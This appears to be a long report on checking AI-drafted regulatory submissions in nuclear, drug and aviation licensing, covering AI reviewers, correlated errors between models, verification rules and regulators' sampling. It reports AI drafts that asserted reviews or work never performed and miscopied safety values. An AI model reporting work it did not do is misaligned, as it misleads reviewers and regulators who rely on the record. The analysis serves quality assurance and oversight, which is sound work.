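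Embedding models have particular difficulty distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions paired with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asked who owned over 15 per cent of a company, and the answers gave an investor's stake as 20 per cent and 5 per cent. A model passed if the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong one's. Average accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, and accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was no better than guessing. The examples came from finance, but there is little reason to expect the same models to distinguish 54 psig from 55 psig.

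*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested similarity methods as detectors of false text and found that the results depended heavily on the kind of error. When Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the method caught about 96 per cent of them without flagging any correct answers. With subtler false answers written by ChatGPT, it could catch about 95 per cent only by flagging every correct answer as well. A supplier's demonstration of a similarity check on obviously misplaced text may therefore be very misleading about how the check will perform on real drafts.

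A language model that read the text did better. GPT-4o-mini caught 67 per cent of ChatGPT's false answers and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the similarity method would wrongly flag about 78 per cent of correct answers at the same detection rate. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so a current model would probably do better.

This exposes a weakness in the AGN-201M design. The second model judges only sentences that the similarity check has flagged, so a false sentence that stays on topic never reaches it. Sending every sentence with a factual claim to the second model would remove this gap, though it would take more computing time. The similarity check would still be useful for finding text unrelated to the sources.

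### Real citations that fail to support the claim

A program can easily confirm that a cited document exists, but checking whether the document supports the sentence is much harder. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that write research reports from web sources. For the strongest models, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to relevant material. But the models' factual accuracy, measured against the cited sources, was only 39 to 77 per cent.

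An AI-written draft can cite a real, relevant source and still misreport what it says. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes an AI-written report that cited a real Chinese appeal judgment about a family property agreement. One party had argued that a clause was a gift contract. The court rejected the argument, but the report presented it as the court's conclusion. An AI-written safety submission could similarly state that engineers adopted a design option they had rejected, because the document that records the rejection also describes the option.

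Automated citation checkers also disagree. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on the same AI-written answers. They judged from about 3 to about 18 per cent of citations unsupported, depending on how strict the checker was. Their agreement about which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. A supplier's claim that 97 per cent of its citations are sound therefore means little unless the supplier names the checker and its settings.

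Citations can make review worse. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which people found answers with more citations more credible, whether or not the sources supported them. A reviewer who sees a page number after every sentence may feel less need to open the page. Citations are still worth requiring, because without them the reviewer has to search thousands of pages for each value, but they help only if someone, or another check, follows them to the source.

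Developers in aviation have adopted much the same design. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes an assistant for drone operators and authorities that combines both kinds of search, requires citations and answers cautiously when evidence is limited. The researchers divided the core European regulations into passages by hand, one for each article or piece of official guidance, to avoid splitting legal requirements.

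They also used ChatGPT to turn each table into text before storing it. This helps the search but can introduce errors. If the model misreads a table, later checks will compare the draft with the misread version and won't catch the mistake. A tool that prepares its sources this way should keep the original table and check important values against it.

### Can AI review an AI draft?

The Department of Energy plans to add a reviewing agent to the Gordian project, whose drafting tool produced the 208-page chapter in a day. The agent will compare AI-generated documents with NRC guidance to "validate that they are ready for submittal". The department is also developing a scheme to give Gordian's performance a confidence grade.

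Comparing a draft with guidance is a sensible way to find missing topics, but it can't establish that the values are right. The guidance lists what an application must cover, while values such as a containment's leakage limit are in the facility's design documents. To check them, the reviewing agent would need those documents as well.

Experts wrote instructions that require Gordian to cite its sources and check its own work, a department spokesperson told Nuclear News. It still had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. The Microsoft tool had a review agent, but its chapter still contained leftover instructions and conversations between agents. These cases show that AI review doesn't guarantee a clean draft, but nobody has published how many errors the checks removed, so they don't show that it is useless.

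The online essay *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* objects that the public cannot judge Gordian's reviewing agent. It considers the arrangement "probably fine", particularly because a human expert also reads the output, but the department has not declared what the agent can remember, which tools it can use or what happens if its activity log fails. If inspectors lose track of nuclear material, operations pause until they re-establish control. The essay says no such rule covers the AI that writes the licensing documents.

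The demand for records is reasonable and fairly easy to meet. An applicant could keep the model version, the instructions, the source passages and every verdict. An outsider could then reconstruct what the agent did, but would not know how many errors it misses. To measure that, someone would have to plant errors in a chapter and publish the detection rate.

Some suppliers describe an AI reviewer in terms the nuclear industry uses for people. Bradley Fox heads Nuclearn, which sells AI tools to nuclear plants. His slides on the NRC's website, *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, cover the process US plants use to decide whether a change needs NRC approval first. Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model, produced a neat screening form with four questions, but the industry guidance has only two. Nuclearn's system breaks an earlier step into more than 80 requests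 to language models. It also assigns an "IV agent", short for independent verification, to challenge the analysis and look for oversights.

Narrow questions are a good idea, and an agent that looks for faults may find some. But an agent's independence depends on its model, sources and instructions, which its label doesn't reveal. Fox is cautious about the most complex evaluations, saying it is difficult to guide AI to the rigour of human engineers.

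*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI review of safety arguments. Four models reviewed four assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets requirements such as safety or security. The cases covered road vehicles, a medical pump and messaging software. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria with three styles of instruction, and repeated each review five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

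The safety case for the painkiller pump included no evidence for its claim that the design prevented overdoses. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing evidence and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash also identified it, but wrongly reported that a claim about underdosing lacked evidence too. The two claims had the same label, G3, which apparently caused the error.

All four models missed some unsupported claims and some repeated labels. They also criticised the cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not supplied. Their overall scores for the cases looked similar, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to zero. An applicant who used just one model could therefore have received quite different advice depending on which one it was.

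Yu and colleagues had no list of the true faults, so the study gives no detection rate. One researcher rated all the reviews for usefulness, coherence and detail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The general recommendation that people should check and complete the AI's review is still sensible, but the study can't show how much human work an AI reviewer would save.

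### When a second model shares the first one's blind spots

Like human reviewers, two models can share a blind spot. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose the first model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the second accepts 5 per cent. If their mistakes are uncorrelated, both models accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, both accept 5 per cent.

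The first model misses 100 of the 1,000 false claims. If the two models' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the second model catches about 75 of those 100 and misses about 25, five times as many as it would miss if the mistakes were unrelated. Someone who tested only the second model would expect it to catch 95 of them.

Correlations of about this size are common. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families and found that a typical pair's written answers had a correlation of 0.25. They also trained simple programs to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of program, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

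Better models may share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate model still makes fewer mistakes overall, so this is no reason to choose a weak one as a reviewer.

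Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Its panel had 21 combinations of model and instructions with an average correlation of 0.36, which gives only about 2.6 effective votes. The panel did outperform every individual judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), by contrast, the best single model beat a nine-model panel clearly on two sets of questions and fell behind by just 0.2 percentage points on a third. Whether a panel is worth its cost therefore has to be tested on the task in question.

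Shared errors can come from the task as well as the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge and finds that they often make errors in the same places. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the task, but the data cannot separate them. For example, any reviewer might confuse two temperatures if a safety report uses the same term for both.

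For regulatory drafts, shared evidence may matter more than shared training. In the AGN-201M system, the second model checks each sentence against the same passages that the first model used. If those passages describe another reactor's highly enriched fuel, the second model may correctly report that they support the sentence. Using a second model from a different company would not fix this problem. Both models may also work from the same list of required topics and miss whatever it leaves out.

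A better arrangement would give the second model its own search, limited to current documents about the specific reactor or drug. The second model could answer a neutral question, such as "What is the fuel's enrichment?", before software compares its answer with the draft. This resembles asking a toxicologist to record the main findings before reading the AI's summary. The second model should then no longer depend on the first model's passages, although both models could still misread the same page in the same way.

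Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. The tester gives each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An applicant could do the same with "the pressure is below the limit" and "the pressure is at or above the limit". A model that consistently chooses the wrong statement would still pass, so passing shows only that the model didn't contradict itself.

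### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

Ordinary software can do some checks more reliably than a language model. Yu and colleagues' models missed some of the repeated labels in the assurance cases, but a short program that counts how often each label appears would find all of them. Similar programs can find missing required headings, broken cross-references and, if someone has recorded which version is current, references to superseded documents.

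The AGN-201M scan compares values as text, so it would report 500 psi and 3.45 megapascals as a conflict even though they are the same pressure after rounding. Mandelli and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add unit conversion. A program that handles units would need to convert both values to pascals, allow for rounding, and distinguish gauge pressure from absolute pressure. Farley's 54 psig, for example, is about 68.7 psi absolute, because gauge pressure excludes atmospheric pressure.

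Each stored value should also carry its unit, conditions, type and source. Two coolant flow rates may differ because they were measured under different conditions, and a safety limit should differ from a normal operating value. If engineers labelled each value as a limit or a range when they entered it, software could reject a sentence that used a limit as the top of a normal range. This would help with the confusion that Gordian showed.

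A scan for conflicts between chapters also misses errors that every chapter repeats. If every chapter gives Farley's containment design pressure as 55 psig but the approved source gives a different value, the scan finds nothing. The program has to compare each value with the approved source as well as with the other chapters.

Recalculation catches errors that comparison can miss. At Farley, a program could take the old power limit and the meter uncertainty, repeat the calculation and get 2,821 megawatts. If the draft had two digits swapped and gave 2,812, the program would flag the error even if every chapter repeated it. In a drug application, a program could recompute the first human dose from the no-observed-adverse-effect levels.

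However, the program's inputs have to come from the source documents. If it takes a doubled dog value from the draft, it will reproduce the draft's wrong dose and report that the arithmetic is correct. Even with inputs from the source, it would not detect an error in the source itself, like the one at Fort Calhoun.

The most dependable way to prevent copying errors is to keep the language model from typing important numbers. The model could write a sentence with a named placeholder for the leakage limit, and software would fill in 5,500 cubic centimetres per second from an approved database. Software could build whole tables the same way. If the Microsoft tool had worked this way, the model could not have written 10,500 instead.

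Idaho's laboratory already has part of what this needs. Sinha Roy and colleagues connected the Microsoft tool to a central store of engineering data and changed its instructions so that the research agent searched the store before reporting that information was unavailable. But the model still turned the records into prose itself, so it could change a value.

With direct insertion, a wrong value in the database spreads to every chapter, so comparing chapters won't reveal the error. The model also still writes the surrounding sentence and could put the correct number next to the wrong component. Someone therefore has to check the database entry against the original report and read the sentence in which the value appears. This is still much less work than checking every copy of the number, and correcting the database corrects all the copies.

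## What checks does a company make before it files?

Nuclear, drug and aviation companies had procedures for checking technical documents long before language models could draft them. Those procedures are generally based on the assumption that a person wrote the text and read the sources while writing it. That may not be true of an AI draft, so a company that leaves its procedures unchanged can end up checking a submission less thoroughly than a reader would assume from the signatures on it.

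### Independent verification in nuclear power

US law requires independent verification of reactor designs. The requirement is in design control, the third of 18 criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the NRC's quality assurance rule. *Design Control*, a handbook for NRC inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints the text. A company can check a design by reviewing it, by repeating the calculations with a different or simpler method, or by testing. The checker must not be the original designer but may work for the same organisation.

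Different checks catch different errors. A reviewer who reads a calculation can catch a wrong input or an unjustified assumption. Repeating the calculation another way can expose a faulty method that a reader would have missed.

Most US nuclear companies meet Appendix B by following NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Under NQA-1, a cursory look doesn't count as verification. A supervisor may verify a subordinate's design only if the supervisor neither dictated a single approach nor chose the design inputs, or if nobody else is competent to do it.

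Appendix B's design criterion clearly applies to the calculations behind a safety analysis report, but less clearly to the report's wording. Many US operators have a separate procedure for the wording, in which someone marks each factual statement and records the document that supports it.

These checks have not caught every error. Appendix B dates from 1970, but Lara and colleagues report that NRC inspectors in the early to mid-1990s found safety analysis reports that did not match the plant or its operating procedures.

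British nuclear companies check the calculations and the argument separately. Condition 14 of every British nuclear site licence requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, the British counterpart of safety analysis reports. A competent colleague normally verifies the calculations and text first. For more significant cases, assessors who had no part in the work then carry out an independent nuclear safety assessment to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the case has missed a hazard. The most significant cases also go to a nuclear safety committee, which condition 13 requires. A company that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell the regulator why.

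An independent assessor would have a good chance of noticing that an AI draft described boric acid control in a gas-cooled reactor, or that it left out the shutdown margin. The assessor would be less likely to notice one miscopied value, because catching copying errors is mainly the verifier's job.

In July 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed Appendix T, whose 11 general criteria US applicants could choose to follow instead of Appendix B. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

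Applicants who chose Appendix T would still have to verify their designs. But when the NRC explains the new design criterion, it does not mention the old condition that the designer and the checker be different people. Appendix T would also require independent, technically qualified assessors with enough freedom from their managers, but these assessors would review the quality programme, not each design. An applicant that uses AI would be wise to keep the old condition in its own procedures, whatever the final rule requires.

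### Source checking and specialist review of drug summaries

Two sets of checks apply to the toxicology in a drug application. US rules on good laboratory practice, in 21 CFR Part 58, require a quality assurance unit independent of the people who run the study. The unit reviews the final study report and confirms that the results match the raw data. Its duty does not extend to the sponsor's summary of many such reports, which AutoIND drafted for Takeda. Checks on that summary depend mainly on the sponsor's own procedures.

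The basic procedure is source checking. The writer marks each number with the report and table it came from, and a second person compares the number with the source. This is a good way to find a wrong unit, a misplaced decimal point or a dose taken from the wrong group of animals. It should have caught the Takeda draft that gave 11 hours for an effect that began at 7 hours. It works less well for sentences without numbers, and it can miss omissions, such as the dose-formulation analyses left out of the Takeda drafts.

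Specialists then check whether the draft interprets the data correctly. A toxicologist judges whether an effect in animals was adverse and whether the no-observed-adverse-effect level follows from the data. The toxicologist would almost certainly reject such a level for a study of cells in a dish. For clinical trials, a physician considers whether the text understates a side effect, and a statistician checks that the analysis supports every claim.

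Many companies also ask a second programmer to produce the main statistical tables from the trial data without looking at the first programmer's code. If the two sets of tables disagree, at least one contains an error. This is a strong check because the second programmer does not start from the first one's answer. But it covers only the tables, so a model could still misdescribe a correct table in the text.

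### The quality unit and manufacturing documents

Manufacturing documents must meet stricter rules than summaries. Under 21 CFR 211.22, a drug manufacturer's quality unit has authority over ingredients, packaging, labels, finished products and production records. It must approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under 21 CFR 211.100, the relevant departments must also draft, review and approve the written procedures for production.

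Another rule, 21 CFR 211.186, requires one person to prepare, date and sign each master production record, and a second person to check it independently and sign it. If an AI agent writes the record, as happened at Purolea, one person must still sign as its preparer and another as its checker.

Reviewers who know the plant can catch a cleaning step that does not suit its equipment or a specification that conflicts with the validated process. Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), by a quality manager at Takeda and the chief executive of GxPilot, recommends a fixed order of work for AI drafts. Staff first assemble the approved source documents. After the model writes the draft, a subject expert compares it with those documents and with the process the site actually uses. The quality unit then decides whether to approve the draft.

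Assembling the sources first is sensible, because people who look for sources after reading a draft may look only for ones that agree with it. Pharmaceutical Technology also accepts that a training outline needs less review than a master production record, as long as a company does not use low risk to justify skipping a legally required check.

### When does a tool need its own assurance?

Aviation has the clearest rule on when engineers may rely on a tool. Aircraft makers develop flight software under a standard called DO-178C, which requires many checks. A companion standard from 2011, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use in this work. Engineers must qualify a tool, meaning they must show that it works as intended, if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A code generator therefore needs no qualification if engineers review and test its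 code as fully as they would code written by a person.

The amount of evidence depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how critical the flight software is. There are five levels, and level 1 is the strictest. The table gives the levels for the most critical flight software, with the nearest equivalent in AI drafting.

| Use of the tool in aviation | Level | Nearest equivalent in AI drafting |
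|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | 1 | A model writes text that nobody checks against the sources |
| It automates one check, and engineers rely on the result to drop or reduce another | 4 | An AI reviewer checks the citations, and the company also drops the specialist's review |
| It automates one check and could miss an error | 5 | An AI reviewer replaces only the check of each sentence against its source |

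The right-hand column is only an analogy, because DO-330 applies to tools for developing software, not to the text of a safety analysis report or a toxicology summary. But the same reasoning works for AI drafting. A company that checks every statement has little need to prove that its drafting tool is accurate, but if it stops checking some sections because the tool has done well so far, it needs strong evidence that the tool is accurate.

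That evidence would be hard to produce for a language model. Even at level 5, engineers have to write down what the tool must do in its intended use and show that it does. For an AI reviewer, the requirement might be to flag any sentence that its cited passage does not support, and the company could test this by planting errors. The results would apply only to the version and setting tested, so after a change the company would have to work out which tests to repeat.

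The Microsoft tool from the Idaho trial shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. It had no version number, so Sinha Roy and colleagues identified it by the date they copied its code, 23 January 2026. Microsoft's government cloud was due to retire the GPT-4o model on 31 March, about a month after they published their report. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences* advises drug companies to ask their contractors which changes to a model or its prompts trigger revalidation. Few contractors could answer that if a supplier could replace the model without telling them.

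Nuclear power has a similar rule for the programs engineers use in design calculations. Under NQA-1, a company must either verify such a program in advance or verify its results each time. Only the second option looks realistic at present for a general-purpose language model that drafts safety documents.

The proposed Appendix T would also require applicants to control any software they use to analyse or verify a design. This requirement would probably cover an AI agent that verifies a design but not a tool that only writes prose. Another part of the proposal would grade computer simulations by how likely they are to give misleading results and how serious the consequences would be. Internal quality procedures would be enough for a low-risk simulation, an outside organisation could confirm a medium-risk one, and the NRC would review a high-risk one. A company could grade the sections of an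 AI-drafted submission in the same way, so that a site description got less review than an accident analysis.

### Who is the author of an AI draft?

Under Appendix B, the people who did the original work cannot verify it. An engineer who prompted a model to write a draft might argue that the model did the work, so the engineer can verify it. This argument has some merit, since people may be more willing to criticise a machine's prose than their own.

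The argument fails because the engineer made many of the decisions that a verifier needs to question. The engineer chose the source documents, wrote the instructions and decided which version of the draft to keep. If the sources included a generic document that gives a containment pressure of 55 psig, the engineer has already accepted that document as suitable and may well accept the number too. NQA-1 sets a closely comparable limit on supervisors, who normally cannot verify a design if they chose its inputs, even if somebody else did the calculation.

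Anyone who prompts the model, chooses its sources or substantially edits the draft should count as an author, and someone else should verify the draft. The roles are less clear when an employee only starts the tool, using sources and instructions that colleagues prepared. That employee could perhaps verify the draft, if competent in the subject, because the colleagues made the important choices.

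Appendix B requires verification by "individuals or groups", which in its ordinary meaning refers to people. Nuclearn's "IV agent", which is also an AI, may find errors, but a company that relied on it alone would not meet the rule. Under the NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements*, an applicant that delegates quality assurance work, such as this checking, to a supplier keeps overall responsibility for it and has to explain how it supervises the work.

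Having different people write the instructions and review the result requires more experts. In the Idaho trial, the safety analysts who reviewed the chapter were independent because they had not helped to write the instructions. But Sinha Roy and colleagues thought the instructions probably missed the topics and level of detail that these analysts expected. If the analysts write the instructions next time, the laboratory will need other analysts to review the result.

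AI drafting can also mean that one fewer person reads the sources. An engineer who writes a section by hand has to read them, and the verifier then reads them again. If the engineer only skims an AI draft before passing it on, the verifier may be the only person who checks it against the sources, even though the file has two signatures. To prevent this, the engineer should trace every statement to its source before the verifier starts.

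### One paragraph from draft to signature

Suppose a drafting tool writes this paragraph for the safety analysis report on the Idaho test facility:

> The reactor will operate inside the containment structure of the former Experimental Breeder Reactor-II. Total leakage from the structure remains below 10,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 psig. A review has confirmed that the new reactor does not affect this limit.

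The facility does use that containment structure, and 10,500 is the figure the Microsoft tool wrote in place of 5,500. The review is fictional, but it resembles the claims in the Farley draft about work that had not been done. The paragraph also omits that the limit applies when the structure is fully isolated, with its openings closed.

The author opens the design description for the containment, finds 5,500 and corrects the number, but misses the other two faults.

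The verifier starts with the design description instead of the draft. After confirming that the description is the current revision, the verifier writes down the limit and its conditions and only then reads the paragraph. This order makes the missing condition easy to spot, and the verifier adds it. The verifier also asks for the document number of the review. Nobody can supply one, so the sentence about the review must be deleted unless an engineer carries out the review. In that case the engineer's report becomes a new source document, and someone else has to verify it.

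An independent safety assessor then asks whether the leakage limit fits the rest of the safety argument. Suppose that the accident analysis assumes a leak of 475 cubic metres a day at the same pressure. The corrected limit agrees with it:

5,500 cm³ per second × 86,400 seconds = 475 m³ per day

The original figure of 10,500 would have given 907 cubic metres, nearly twice the leakage in the accident analysis. The assessor could have caught the wrong number even if the author and the verifier had both missed it, because the assessor's comparison starts from a different document. The comparison would not have helped if the accident analysis had taken its leakage figure from the faulty draft.

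Last, a manager signs the section. The manager will rarely repeat the technical work, so the signature mainly confirms that the right people have finished their checks. The company should keep a record like this one:

| Record | Entry for this paragraph |
|---|---|
| Tool and model | Microsoft drafting tool, code of 23 January 2026; exact version of GPT-4o |
| Instructions | Section template, search settings and date of the run |
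| Sources | Containment design description, with revision and page; all passages that the search returned |
| Original draft | The three sentences exactly as the tool wrote them |
| Changes | Author: 5,500 in place of 10,500. Verifier: new condition, "when fully isolated"; no third sentence |
| Reviewers | Name and role of each, the documents they opened and the values they found there |
| Sign-off | Name, date and the exact version that the manager approved |

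The entry for reviewers should list the pages they opened, because a signature alone does not show whether anybody looked at the design description. The original draft is worth keeping because it may be impossible to reproduce. The same instructions can give different text on a second run, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time someone asks about the draft.

Pharmaceutical Technology describes a less demanding standard for drug manufacturing, under which companies need not keep every informal prompt. They would keep the approved sources, the main checks and changes, the quality unit's clearance, the effective date and the version history. That is reasonable for early experiments. But once a draft enters formal review, storing it costs almost nothing, and a company can compare it with the final version to count the errors its reviewers found. If a company relies on the AI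 workspace to store approvals or review history, FDA's rules on electronic records (Part 11) may also apply to that workspace.

### Errors the older procedures were not designed to find

Sinha Roy and colleagues used the Idaho laboratory's criteria for reviewing documents written by people. They concluded that the criteria do not transfer well to AI drafts, partly because the tool's output varies even when given the same instructions. They called for new measures specific to nuclear documents. The older checks for medicines have similar gaps.

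A traditional source check can easily miss a claim that somebody did some work. An engineer who describes an analysis normally knows whether it took place, so the checker concentrates on the numbers. A statement such as "Existing design conditions have been reviewed" contains no number to check. A company can prevent this by requiring a document number for every statement that someone reviewed, calculated or tested something.

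Provisional values cause a similar problem. Lara and colleagues define an assumption as a statement that people accept as true without a thorough demonstration. A human author usually knows which values the designers still expect to change, but a model may write a provisional value as confidently as a final one. The verifier will find the same number in the source and may approve it. The source documents should therefore mark each value with a status, such as "assumed" or "final", and the draft should repeat that label.

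Document control, the system that keeps staff from using outdated versions, can also stop a model from using a superseded report if the company removes the report from the tool's library. But it does not stop the model from citing a current, approved document about another reactor, so the checker has to confirm that each source applies to the plant or drug in the filing and supports the sentence that cites it.

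AI drafting also removes an informal safeguard against omissions. A human writer who has read every study report may remember an odd finding and ask why the summary leaves it out. When AI writes the draft, perhaps nobody has read all the reports.

Revisions also need a different kind of check. When a person changes one paragraph, the rest of the section normally stays the same, so reviewers look only at the marked change. But if the company reruns the tool to include a new test result, the model may reword sentences that a verifier has already approved. Software should compare the old and new versions in full, and any changed sentence should lose its approval until someone checks it again.

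The older procedures also treat each document separately, which makes sense when different people write them. But a fault in a shared template or model can affect every draft that depends on it, as happened with the missing dose-formulation analyses at Takeda. When a checker finds such a fault in one summary, the company has to correct it and find every other document that used the same template or model version, including any already filed. It can do this only if it recorded which template and model version it used for each document at the time.

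## What can the regulator's own review catch?

The regulator is the first reader of a submission that doesn't work for the applicant. Its staff decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion about safety. They do not proofread, so they are much more likely to find a missing analysis or an unsuitable method than a miscopied number in a routine paragraph.

### An application's route through the NRC

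The review of a request to raise a reactor's power, like Farley's, covers about 120 technical areas and is divided among 17 technical branches, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a presentation by NRC branch chief Nakanishi. The agency aims to finish in under 12 months.

Staff begin with an acceptance review, which normally takes about 25 working days for a licence amendment. They check whether the request contains enough information for specialists to start work. This step mainly exposes omissions, such as a missing analysis or an unjustified change. The AGN-201M draft, with its 201 gap markers, would probably fail. The same draft with plausible text in place of the markers might pass, because staff at this stage check that the applicant has addressed each topic, not that every statement is true.

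In the technical review, specialists compare the request with NRC rules and guidance and look for unsuitable methods, optimistic assumptions and results that make no physical sense. A thermal power of 600 megawatts for a test facility limited to 20 would be hard to miss. For some questions, staff run their own calculations with programs such as MELCOR, which simulates severe accidents. An independent calculation can reveal that a result is wrong even if nobody has spotted the faulty input, but a small error may be mistaken for the normal difference between two programs' results.

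Staff can also audit the applicant by reading its unfiled calculations and other internal documents. An audit is the best chance to compare a submission with its source documents. If the applicant says in a submission that engineers have reviewed the existing design conditions, an auditor can ask to see the review. But staff choose which documents to examine, so an audit will not catch a false claim about a subject they leave out.

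When NRC staff need a fact or an explanation on the formal record, they send the applicant a request for additional information. These requests often expose conflicting values and poorly supported conclusions. From April to June 2026, staff sent 69 requests to operating reactors and 103 to fuel facilities, according to the agency's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). In 11 of the 69, staff only asked the applicant to confirm information they had already identified. The counts are a poor measure of errors, since a request may concern a correct statement that the applicant explained badly. They also don't show whether AI wrote the text that prompted the request.

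Finally, staff write a safety evaluation, which gives the reasons for their decision. Nakanishi's outline of the process includes a draft evaluation "with holes" at the same stage as the requests for additional information. Much like gap markers, the holes show which facts the staff still need. Drafting the evaluation this way does not test statements that the evaluation does not depend on. Staff also often restate the applicant's description of the plant, so an error they miss can end up in the NRC's own document.

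Some applications then go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. NRC staff expect the committee will not need to review most requests to raise a reactor's power output, according to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a paper from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association. Most of these requests would therefore get one fewer independent review.

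### How FDA review differs

The FDA usually receives more of the underlying data. For a new drug's marketing application, it gets records on individual trial participants, so its statisticians can repeat the main analyses and find a wrong result in a summary without visiting the company. For a first trial in people, reviewers have the animal data but only thirty days before the trial may begin.

FDA inspectors can also visit factories, laboratories and trial sites to compare original records with what the sponsor filed. They may find an altered laboratory result or a manufacturing step that the application describes wrongly. The agency does not inspect every site for every application.

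The FDA has fallen behind on routine inspections. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that nearly 2,000 drug plants, 42 per cent of those registered, were overdue for a safety check as of 2024. It also reports that fewer than 18 per cent of generic drug applications won approval in the first round of review in the 2024 fiscal year. The FDA therefore sends many applications back, but a failed first round can result from a problem at the factory as well as an error in the text.

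### What a sample of statements can find

Suppose that a submission contains 10,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. Regulatory staff choose 300 at random, compare each with its source and recognise every error they meet. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 20/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45 per cent. (It is nearer 46 per cent if they never pick the same statement twice.) More often than not, they would find nothing wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one error, they would need to check about 1,500 statements. If they recognised only half of the errors in front of them, which is close to some of the better results from the hospital experiments, a sample of 300 would give them a 26 per cent chance.

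Even a successful check leaves most of the errors in place, because the sample contains an average of 0.6 errors. The check is mainly useful as a warning. One wrong value can lead staff to ask how it got there, and the applicant may then have to recheck everything that came from the same template.

Regulators don't actually choose at random. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 statements matter most to safety, such as operating limits and the inputs to accident analyses, and that staff check 300 of those. The chance that they check any particular one of the 500 is 60 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in a random sample of the whole document. Their chance of finding at least one error now depends on where the errors are:

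| Errors among the 500 most important statements | Errors elsewhere | Random check of 300 | Check of 300 among the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 45% | 99% |
| 1 | 19 | 45% | 60% |
| 0 | 20 | 45% | 0% |

This is a sensible way to protect the public, because the errors in the last row are less likely to hurt anyone. But finding no errors this way gives staff almost no information about the other 9,500 statements. The approach also depends on staff knowing which statements matter. The wrong leakage limit in the Idaho draft, for example, appeared in a description of the building, which might look routine to someone who didn't know that an accident analysis could depend on the limit.

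The NRC has become more systematic in choosing where to focus its reviews. Since October 2025, it has used a graded approach for most requests to amend an operating reactor's licence, according to its report for January to March 2026. Staff concentrate on the areas of highest safety and risk significance, and the agency encourages the use of earlier decisions on similar requests as precedent. Requests to increase a reactor's power have a separate graded approach.

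### The Boeing 737 MAX

Targeted review fails if the assessors use outdated information to choose what to examine. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not involve AI. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In that version, the software could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

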